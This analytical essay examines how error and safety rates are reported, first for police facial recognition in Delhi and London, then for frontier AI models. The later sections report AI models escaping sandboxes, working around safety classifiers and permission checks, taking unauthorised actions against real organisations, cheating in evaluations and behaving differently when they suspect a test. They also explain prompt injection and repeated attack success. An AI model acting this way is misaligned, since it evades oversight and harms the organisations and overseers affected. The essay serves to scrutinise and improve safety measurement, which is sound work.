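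The 12% can't be applied to the whole list either, which would give about 350 false matches among the 2,873, because the 205 were not a random sample. They were accused of some of the gravest crimes, and such people are more likely to be in prison than those facing minor charges. The same check on the other 2,668 would probably find a smaller share in jail, even if the software had been wrong about them just as often.

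The real error rate may also differ between the groups. A group with many members in prison has fewer people who could have come to the protest, so a larger share of its matches will be false. For the whole list, the check shows only that at least 25 of the 2,873 matches (0.9%) were wrong.

Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reported that at least 25 of the 2,873 had been in jail. This is true, but it omits that the check covered only 205 people. Using 2,873 as the denominator instead of 205 makes the problem look about 14 times smaller.

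The police seem to accept that the 25 were not at the protest, although the dates of the matches are odd. The system identified three of them on 24 July, 21 on 25 July and one on 26 July. If officers ran a batch of older footage through the software on 25 July, a suspect could have attended on 20 July, gone to jail and still have been correctly matched. But according to a caption in Hindustan Times' *Delhi Police files new FIR against 2,800 people with criminal antecedents* (2026), police later found that 25 of the 2,873 had been in jail and not at the protest. Since the number is the same, these are probably the newspaper's 25 and not the result of a check on the full list, which would very likely have found at least one more prisoner among the other 2,668.

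The evidence doesn't support Civilsdaily's view that the 25 matches are a sign of failures in the database and the matching rather than of borderline pictures. The police have not published the similarity scores, so some of the 25 could have been lookalikes just above the threshold. Others could have been correct matches to pictures that the police had filed under the wrong name.

### What the police promised to check

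Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* reports that the police promised to confirm a person's identity and presence at the protest before taking any action, so they were not asking the court to treat a match as proof. A special team would examine only people with records for serious offences. By the police's account, the 25 are errors that a later step should catch.

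That is a reasonable design if the later check works. Officers in London could ask a matched person for documents within minutes, but police in Delhi may have to work out weeks later where somebody was on a particular day in July. Civilsdaily notes that the police have set no public standard or deadline for these checks and have no duty to report the results. A prisoner is also the easiest person to clear, because the prison register shows where they were, while someone who was at home alone has no such record.

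On 1 September the Supreme Court used its extraordinary powers to quash the cases against student protesters across India, but it let Delhi Police open a single new case against the 2,873, limited to bodily harm and destruction of property (Telangana Today's *Supreme Court quashes FIRs against student protesters across India* (2026)).

"We don't say they are offenders," Chief Justice Surya Kant said at the hearing of the people on the police list, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC quashes Jantar Mantar protest FIRs across India*. Vrinda Grover, one of the lawyers, pointed out that the police had presented the 2,873 only as apparently present, not as apparently involved in any offence. Another lawyer, N. Hariharan, asked for the names, and the court ordered the police to file the list. Telangana Today nevertheless described the 2,873 as people "who were present", although jail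 records that came out three days later showed that some were not.

The police opened the new case in October. Mishra (2026), in *CJP protest*, reports that the force's Crime Branch will investigate whether the violence was planned and who was responsible, and will consider the role of the people the software identified. Hindustan Times describes it as a case against 2,800 people. The difference matters to anyone on the list, who may be a possible lead or already a target of the investigation.

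The Supreme Court has also agreed to hear A.A. Rahim's petition against face recognition at protests. Rahim, a member of the upper house of Parliament, wants the court to make the authorities disclose their technologies, databases and suppliers, and let people see and delete their data. Those disclosures would help establish how large the database is and whom it covers. To show how many of the 2,873 were really at Jantar Mantar, the police would also have to publish the results of their field checks, including how many people they could neither confirm nor rule out.

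## How the press, the public and politicians read the figures

Most of the disputed figures were calculated correctly. Cardiff's 92% differed from the true share of false alerts only by a rounding error, and London's 81% and one in 1,000 both followed from counts that neither side challenged. If readers were misled, it was because they mistook a share of the alerts for a share of the crowd, or the reverse.

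Some professional readers misread the figures. Journalists called the Cardiff figure a false positive rate, and two High Court judges defined the false alarm rate in a way that fits a different measure. *Beyond face value* (2019), a report on public attitudes by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, says that more than 90% of matches were incorrect and within two sentences refers to an exceptionally high error rate. It is harder to know what ordinary newspaper readers understood, because nobody seems to have run an experiment with face recognition figures. The closest evidence comes from experiments on medical tests.

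### Experiments on false alarms

Researchers told 24 experienced doctors that 0.3% of people have bowel cancer, and that a test detects half of the cancers and wrongly gives a positive result to 3% of healthy people. When asked how likely it was that a patient with a positive result had cancer, the doctors gave answers ranging from 1% to 99%.

The problem is easier with counts. Of 10,000 people, 30 have cancer, and 15 of those 30 test positive. About 299 of the 9,970 healthy people also test positive. That makes 314 positive results, of which 15, or about 5%, are right. The test's 3% false positive rate corresponds to the FPIR of a face recognition system, and the 95% of positive results that are wrong corresponds to the share of alerts that are false.

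Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students 15 such problems, some with percentages and some with counts. In the standard wording, the students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) describe a similar gain among doctors, from 10% to 46%.

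Later studies found that fewer people get the answer right in either format. McDowell and Jacobs set out to reconcile twenty years of this research in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (2016). Their finished meta-analysis found that, on average, 4% of people solved the problems with percentages and 24% with counts, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Weber and colleagues found that many people who failed with counts had converted them back into percentages. In another experiment, with 342 college students, counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

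These results are most relevant to the Met's figure of one in 1,000. To get from that rate to the chance that an alert is right, a reader has to do the same calculation as the doctors, but without knowing how many people on the watchlist walked past. Even a statistician could not do this from the Met's figure alone. With a TPIR of 70%, for example, precision would be 7% if one passer-by in 10,000 was on the watchlist and 88% if one in 100 was.

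Readers could understand the 81% without any calculation, as long as they remembered that it was a share of the alerts. "Eight of 42" makes this easier, because 42 is obviously not the size of a London crowd, and it also shows how little evidence there was. But it leaves out the number of people scanned, so readers can't use it to work out a passer-by's risk of a false match. A fuller version would be that the cameras scanned roughly 34,000 faces (if the Met's rate was right) and raised 42 alerts. Officers confirmed eight of these as correct and 14 as wrong, and never settled the other 20.

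Big Brother Watch (2025) reported that 80% of the people the Met's cameras had wrongly flagged were Black, but did not say how many people that was. "Eight of the ten people" would have shown readers both how lopsided the result was and how few cases it came from.

### What people believe about accuracy

The headlines do not seem to have persuaded most people that the software was usually wrong. For *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology*, Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 3,100 people in Britain, Australia and the United States around January 2020, six months after the 81% figure appeared. About 74% thought the technology was accurate at finding the right person in a database. British respondents were more doubtful that it could recognise someone whose appearance had changed, and only half thought it could. The respondents were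 recruited online, and the questions were about databases rather than street cameras, so the survey is only indirect evidence of how people read the London figures.

The same survey asked how accurate the technology would need to be before people would accept its use to identify anyone in society. About 77% chose 90% or 100%, but the question did not specify which kind of accuracy. The London trials would have easily met a 90% standard if accuracy was measured across all the faces scanned (about 99.9%), but would have fallen far short if it was measured as the share of alerts that officers confirmed (19%).

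Public support for police use of face recognition was fairly high throughout. The London Policing Ethics Panel's survey of 1,092 people, published in May 2019, found that 57% considered police use acceptable. Counter Terror Business reported that about 83% supported it for finding serious offenders and that more than a third were concerned about privacy. Ritchie and colleagues report that support fell to 55% for minor crimes and below half for nuisance behaviour. The survey was published a year after the 98% and 92% headlines, though many respondents may never have seen them.

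The best recent survey is the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), which polled a random sample of 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025. It found that 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, notes that independent surveys had similar results. Only a quarter of the Home Office's respondents had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of the technology.

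From a list of possible concerns, 49% chose the risk that the police would falsely identify a suspect, but only 19% chose the technology being unreliable or inaccurate. These answers can be consistent, because someone may think that mistakes are rare and still worry about what happens to the person misidentified. The most common concern was misuse or hacking, at 68%.

A comparison of two surveys suggests that improved accuracy alone has done little to change people's minds. Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, writing for the University of Reading, report that in January 2026 almost 80% of people in England and Wales were comfortable with police using face recognition to look for people on a watchlist. In 2020 the figure for the UK was 79%. Between the two surveys, the false share of the Met's alerts fell from 87.5% at Oxford Circus to less than 1%. Over the same period, trust in the police to use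 the technology responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%. That drop is too large to be chance alone, but the two surveys covered slightly different populations.

Ritchie and Gray argue that people's knowledge of how accurate the technology is may not always be up to date, which could explain why comfort did not rise. But their own example shows how hard it is to inform people with a single number. They write that the software police use to search their databases returns the correct identity in 99% of cases. That figure covers only searches for people who are in the database, so it leaves out the false matches that the laboratory found for people who were not.

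Information about bias might have more effect. When Ritchie and colleagues asked people to imagine that the technology was more accurate for White people than for others, only 37% agreed with its use. The Home Office's survey could not measure this reaction to real results, because the government did not disclose the bias in the database software until December 2025. According to The Record's *British officials seek to expand facial recognition tech use*, the government published the survey and then, hours later on the same day, the laboratory's findings.

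Trust in the police predicts people's views on police face recognition better than any belief about error rates does. In the Home Office survey, support was 81% among those who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020), in *Live facial recognition*, found that people in London who trusted the police and saw them as legitimate were more likely to accept the cameras and seemed less worried about privacy.

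Polls in 2026 suggest that Londoners are wary, even though the Met's alerts are now nearly always right. Jaffer's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports that two-thirds worried about the effects of errors and 72% wanted the public to have a say in how police use the technology. The Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) found that most of the 36 Londoners in its three focus groups supported more police technology, but with conditions.

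Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) reports an "8% increase in scepticism" in a year. Without the starting figure, readers can't tell whether scepticism rose by eight percentage points, for example from 25% to 33%, or by 8% of its earlier level, for example from 25% to 27%.

### What ministers and MPs did with the numbers

Ministers have mostly avoided the argument about error rates by quoting arrests. In the foreword to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), Sarah Jones, the policing minister, wrote that the Met had recorded 962 arrests "as a direct result of using live facial recognition". She did not give the number of alerts or false alerts for the same period, which the Met had published in its annual report about five weeks earlier.

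The consultation warns that accuracy depends on factors such as the quality and age of the pictures and the number of people in the database. But these examples don't include the threshold, and the consultation gives no error rates. It says only that "face matching algorithms are faster and more accurate".

In November 2026 the government announced its plans for legislation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes new software for searching stored pictures as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The software is apparently the Idemia software, whose perfect laboratory result with a few hundred volunteers can't prove that it is unbiased.

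| Government statement | Left out |
|---|---|
| 962 arrests in London in a year | 2,077 alerts, ten of them false; more than 3 million faces |
| 173 arrests in the Croydon pilot | One false alert; more than 470,000 people passing |
| 86 registered sex offenders stopped at the 2026 carnival, seven arrested | 221 alerts, one recorded as false; about 293,000 faces |
| New software "highly accurate and without bias" | Error rates, thresholds and number of people tested |

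Only the carnival statement includes a useful denominator, which shows that police arrested about 8% of the sex offenders they stopped. The error counts missing from the first three rows were very low, so leaving them out did not make the cameras look more accurate. Quoting them would have helped the government's case, but it would also have drawn attention to the fact that eight of the ten people the Met's cameras had wrongly flagged were Black.

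The Home Office told Parliament in December 2025 that it wanted a law to allow the use of face recognition "at significantly greater scale". At that scale, the total number of false alerts matters as well as the rate, because the total rises in proportion to the number of faces scanned.

In a letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentary committee later asked the government how the Home Office tracks arrests that follow a wrong identification, and requested "the number of such incidents that have taken place." The letter refers to a Guardian report from February 2026 about police who arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away after a face recognition error. The number of wrongful arrests would be valuable, but to know how often the process fails, the committee would also need the number of arrests that relied on the technology.

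The planned law would allow police to use face recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. If that makes forces choose locations more carefully, a larger share of the people passing will be on the watchlist and precision will rise. But with about 18,000 people on the Met's lists, officers could believe that a wanted person might be on almost any busy street in London.

### Whether accuracy was the right complaint

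If campaigners oppose the cameras because 98% of alerts are false, the police can respond by reducing false alerts and keeping the cameras. By 2025 the Met could say that it had done this. Critics who had relied on error rates then had weaker evidence, although many of their other objections were as strong as before. Parliament had still not passed a specific law on face recognition, and passers-by had still not consented to being scanned.

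Some objections get stronger as the software improves, because a camera that recognises everyone is a better tool for recording who attended a protest. Garbett argues that scanning everyone reverses the presumption of innocence, an objection that would apply even if the system never made a mistake. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called it "alarming" that the Met had scanned more than three million people in a year. The Met divides its false alerts by that same total to show that they are rare.

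Campaigners now put more weight on these arguments. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) opens with intrusion and the lack of legislation. In June 2026, digital rights groups wrote jointly to the Home Office to ask for what they considered the minimum human rights protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). Supporters of regulated use can also make their case without error rates. The legal scholar Asress Gikay has criticised calls for bans and, in *Policing Facial Recognition* (2025), argues for a "more honest debate". Gikay (2026) told the government that some deployments should need independent authorisation, which would make sense however accurate the technology is.

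But the criticism of error rates also achieved things that arguments about consent probably would not have. The figures for the Cardiff final became public because a journalist asked for them. The Court of Appeal based its 2020 equality ruling on the force's failure to check whether the software made more mistakes with some groups. Laboratory tests then showed that NEC's software falsely matched far more Black volunteers at low thresholds, which gave the police a concrete reason to avoid those settings. A later test led the Home Office to admit that its database software produced more wrong matches for Black and Asian people on some settings, as Eastern Eye reported in *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

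Critics can take only some of the credit for the improvement. South Wales Police had raised its threshold months before the 92% figure became public, and suppliers around the world were improving their software anyway. Criticism more plausibly affected disclosure. The Met now publishes the number of false alerts for every deployment, and it had little reason to do so unless it expected people to ask.

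Relying on error rates was reasonable in 2018, when most alerts were false and little independent testing existed. Big Brother Watch was mistaken to still lead with a figure of 84.7% in 2023, when most alerts in the latest period were correct. By then the better questions about accuracy were how many wanted people the cameras missed and whether errors affected some groups more than others.

The government now says that police technologies "must be rigorously and independently tested against bias". The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Outsiders will be able to check the results only if those standards require forces to publish their thresholds and the counts behind their percentages.

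## Safety rates in frontier AI reports: the same questions of denominator, threshold and volume

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety rates with most major releases, often in a report called a system card. They can usually count both the failures and the total, because they have the records of their own tests. The police have no such total, because nobody knows how many wanted people walk past a camera van. A single percentage from a developer can still mislead readers, for much the same reasons as in policing.

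### What a hallucination rate counts

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59%.

The company calculates the 59% by dividing the wrong answers by the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The figure is therefore not the share of the model's answers that are false. If a model with this rate got 80% of the questions right, it would give wrong answers to 59% of the other 20%, or about 12% of all questions. It would have answered about 92% of the questions, so about 13% of its answers would be false.

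The table applies the 59% to three levels of accuracy. The middle one, 67%, was the best score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a ranking that predates GPT-6.2's release.

| Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 30% | 37% |
| 67% | 59% | 19% | 23% |
| 80% | 59% | 12% | 13% |

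Someone who has just read an answer needs the last column, just as an officer needs the false share of alerts. But that column applies only to this test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test consists of 3,000 questions, which the company asks each model once. Even the best model in the ranking failed on a third of them, so they are probably harder than most of what people ask a chatbot.

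A model can also lower its hallucination rate by not answering. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the ranking, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly everything it didn't know. A model that refused every question would score 0%, just as a camera that is switched off raises no false alerts. Artificial Analysis therefore scores accuracy separately and gives it twice the weight in its overall index.

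The confidence a model needs before it answers a question works like the match threshold on a face recognition camera. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The two models had about the same score for correct answers minus incorrect ones.

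A model can also improve on both counts. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol. The hallucination rate had fallen by slightly less than half, from 92% to 51%, but accuracy had also risen by four percentage points. If accuracy rose from 55% to 59%, for example, wrong answers fell from 41% of all questions to 21%. The claim was therefore fair as a description of wrong answers across all questions, rather than of the hallucination rate it quoted.

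### When dangerous conversations are rare

AI companies also run classifiers, programs that scan conversations and flag those that might help someone do serious harm. Suppose a classifier scans 10 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, and flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 0.1% of the others. That makes 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so by the precision formula used for the cameras, fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000.

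Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the classifier only blocks the reply, it interrupts about 10,000 harmless conversations, which is annoying but much milder than a police stop. If employees spend five minutes reading each flagged conversation, they need about 840 hours to find the 95 dangerous ones. If the company reported every flag to the police, nearly all the reports would be about innocent people.

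To do this calculation for a real product, a reader needs the false positive rate and some idea of how common dangerous requests are. The summary of Anthropic's system card compares false positives only in words. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on another model, Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. That is a reasonable way to set a threshold, but a customer can't tell from it whether the classifiers block one harmless request in 100 or one in 10,000.

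Anthropic gave actual counts when it searched its own records for serious incidents. Some of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a set-up mistake had connected the models to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as serious.

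Only about one in 2.3 million of the first scan's flags led to an incident. The scan was still useful, because it searched for internet access, which harmless transcripts can also show, and it filtered out 98% of the transcripts. But the second stage had to be much more accurate than the classifier in the example. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would have flagged about 9,200 harmless transcripts.

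The four known incidents also served as a small test of the search, like police staff on a test watchlist. The search found all four. By the usual calculation, a search that detects only 47% of incidents would find four out of four one time in 20. The detection rate may be much higher, but four cases are too few to establish that. They may also have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

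In an earlier search, in July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It later discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident.

A detection rate also covers only the conversations that a classifier scans. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's bioweapon classifiers did not cover these chats for eleven months, until April 2026. If a classifier detects 95% of the dangerous conversations it scans, but a fifth of all dangerous conversations are never scanned, it detects only 76% of the total.

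### One attempt and a hundred

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Developers usually report the share of attacks that succeed. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

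1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attacker with a 1% success rate has a 99% chance of failing on each attempt. The chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance of getting through at least once is 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Lengthening a watchlist has the same effect on false matches. But attacks on an AI model are rarely independent. Suppose a developer tests 100 tasks, and attacks always succeed on one of them and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one task at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding, because repeating an attack on a secure task doesn't make it work.

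Real attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from each failure and keep whatever nearly worked. Defenders can react too, for instance by closing an account after several suspicious attempts. Knowing the success rate after 100 attempts therefore requires making 100 attempts, preferably with a tester who adapts along the way.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, gives results of this kind. About 0.1% of single attempts succeeded. After 100 attempts the success rate was 4.8%, or 6.1% when the model reasoned at length before acting. If each attempt had independently had a 0.1% chance of success, the rate after 100 would have been 9.5%. The lower result could mean that the successes were concentrated in a few weak spots, but it could also come from rounding. A true single-attempt rate of 0.05% would round to 0.1%, and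 100 independent attempts at that rate would give 4.9%.

For attacks through a web browser, the same card reports how many test environments attackers breached at least once. They breached one of 148 with Mythos Preview (0.7%) and 80% with Opus 4.6, an older model. The improvement is large, although one breach in 148 is compatible with a long-run rate of nearly 4%. The 0.7% is not comparable with a rate per attempt, because each breached environment counts once, however many attempts the breach took.

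Secondhand summaries often leave out this distinction. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, lists Fable 5's result for attacks on coding tasks as "0.41%", with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios breached within 200 attempts, a persistent attacker would succeed less than a hundredth as often.

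At the other extreme, VentureBeat summed up an Anthropic system card by saying that persistent attackers got past the defences more than half the time. The right figure for a customer lies between the success rate for a single attempt and the rate for unlimited attempts, and depends on how many times an attacker can try before somebody notices.

### Rates from designed tests

In November 2026 Anthropic reported tests in which it deliberately weakened the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can access. Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer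 Sandbox Escapes*, also says that the results come from controlled tests.

The scenarios gave the model an opening to leave its sandbox that most real tasks don't offer, so a customer can't conclude that it will leave in 3.1% of real tasks. To estimate the rate in use, the customer would have to multiply 3.1% by the share of real tasks with a similar opening. If that share was one in 10,000, the model would leave its sandbox about three times in a million tasks. If it was one in 100, it would do so about 310 times. The model may also take real openings more or less often than it took the ones the testers designed.

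The test is more useful for comparing models. Mythos 5.2 went outside about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, which is a large improvement if both faced the same scenarios. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much.

Results from real use have the opposite weakness. The September system card reports that, during internal use, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched helper programs with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). But most completions never run into a classifier or a broken check, so this rate is open to the same objection as the police's errors per face scanned. The share of blocked tasks in which the model tried to get round the block would be more informative.

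The rate also depends on whether the denominator is completions or whole tasks. If a model misbehaves once during a task that takes 1,000 completions, the rate is 0.1% of completions but 100% of tasks. This helps to explain how such low rates can coexist with the 21% in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), where Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had given the model a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. With so few runs, the long-run rate under those conditions could be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

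Safeguards can make two versions of one model behave very differently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but only Fable has the strong cyber and biology safeguards needed for general release. A result for Mythos is therefore better evidence of what the model can do than of what an ordinary Fable user will see.

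The denominator also matters when a model refuses some tests. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, says that Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out. That figure excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped the weakest one unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there.

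After one of its own incidents, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The strength of the 0% result depends on the number of cases, as it did for the laboratory's zero false alerts. Zero in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with one as high as about 0.3%.

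Models may also handle a test based on a known incident better than they handle the next, unknown incident. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on such tests.

Someone also has to decide which cases count. In London, an officer did this by comparing two pictures. AISI used another AI model to read test transcripts and label attempts to cheat, meaning actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the automated judge may miss cases.

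That is right only if the judge misses more cheating runs than it wrongly flags honest ones. If a model cheats in 2% of runs, and the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 1% of honest runs, the measured rate will be 2.6%, which is too high. AISI revised its judge several times to reduce false positives, so its rate may not be inflated in this way, but false positives distort the rate more when the behaviour is rare.

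AISI also points out that cheating could become more harmful even if its rate stayed the same, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

### When the model suspects a test

AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this as one sign that oversight is getting more difficult. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

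But the 96% does not show that the model behaved better. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic measured awareness in its own tests of Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the model's internal workings, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A low score can mean that the model noticed a test without acting on it. Only a score of 6 or more meant that its suspicion of a test had influenced a specific choice. By that standard the rate was 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A threshold of 2 would have given a higher figure from the same transcripts.

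The choice of evidence made an even bigger difference with Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said it thought it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The earlier model had said so in 11%, so a developer who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that the problem was rare and shrinking.

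All these rates come from tests, but how often a model suspects a test during real work matters just as much. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases where it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of them. If it is suspicious in 5% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 9.5% of those, about 24 times as often. If it is as suspicious in real use as in tests, the test rate will match the real one.

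Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. The effect could be larger or smaller in Mythos 5.2. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's system card for the model gives little or no information about which way suspicion changed its behaviour, or by how much.

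METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already raised this concern in March about Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

### METR's review of a "low" risk

The August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, was low. In February Anthropic had called it very low. The incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Readers cannot tell from "very low" and "low" alone whether its estimate had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

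In October, METR published a review of this conclusion by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low for models up to July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion may not hold for the next model.

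The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is the problem of the unknown miss rate again, applied to a whole risk assessment. A "low" verdict is much stronger evidence if the assessment would rarely return it when the risk is high. Suppose an assessment returns "low" nine times in ten when the risk is low, and six times in ten when it is high. After a "low" verdict, a reader who began with even odds should think there is a 60% chance that the risk is low. If the assessment returned "low" only once in ten when the risk was high, that chance would be 90%.

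METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the published evidence, so outside readers would have had a slightly too favourable picture even if every published number was correct.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR had much more access to private data for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI could speed up its own development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

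### Where the comparison with face recognition fails

Test awareness has no equivalent in face recognition. The software gives a pair of pictures the same score in a trial as in an ordinary police operation. Volunteers may differ from wanted people in how they walk and where they look, but choosing volunteers better can fix that. Designing an AI test that a very capable model can't recognise is much harder.

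Face recognition and AI models also face different opponents. Some people wanted by the police lower their heads or avoid the cameras, but they rarely get 100 attempts or learn why an attempt failed. Someone attacking an AI model can try many times and adjust each time, so attacks may succeed more often after the developer has published a success rate.

Results for AI models also go out of date faster. The British laboratory filmed its volunteers in 2022 and could still use the footage to test new software in 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. By the time METR's review of the July models appeared in October, a newer model was already in use.

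Average error rates are more useful for face recognition cameras than for AI models because the cameras' errors are more alike. A false match can be frightening or humiliating, and a missed suspect may commit another crime, but the harm from either is limited. AI errors range from giving a wrong date to helping with a biological weapon. Anthropic's four break-ins were fewer than one in 100 million of the transcripts it searched, but that rate hardly matters to the organisations affected. For the worst kinds of harm, developers need to know whether a single failure is possible and what would stop it.

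An identity check can usually establish whether a face match is right, but no such check exists for whether a model is misaligned. Cotra notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Even in AISI's cheating tests, where the rules were written down, models often described their forbidden actions as allowed, and the institute could not rule out that some of them had misunderstood the task.

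## Dangerous-capability results: cut-offs, effort and what a report must state

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give serious help with an attack, such as a biological or cyber attack. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic, for instance, defines a level called CB-1, at which a model could significantly help someone with a basic science education to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. At the next level, CB-2, a model could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

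The argument about police cameras was mostly about false alerts, but in these evaluations the costly error is a miss. If a developer wrongly decides that a model is dangerous, some biologists get refusals they didn't deserve. If it wrongly decides that the model is harmless, it may release something that helps a person start an epidemic. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the capability. Extra safeguards are worth having when

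*p* > cost of needless safeguards / (cost of needless safeguards + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as needless safeguards, safeguards are worthwhile as soon as *p* exceeds 1%. The developer therefore needs strong evidence that the capability is absent, and the model's failure on a test is strong evidence only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for this effort.

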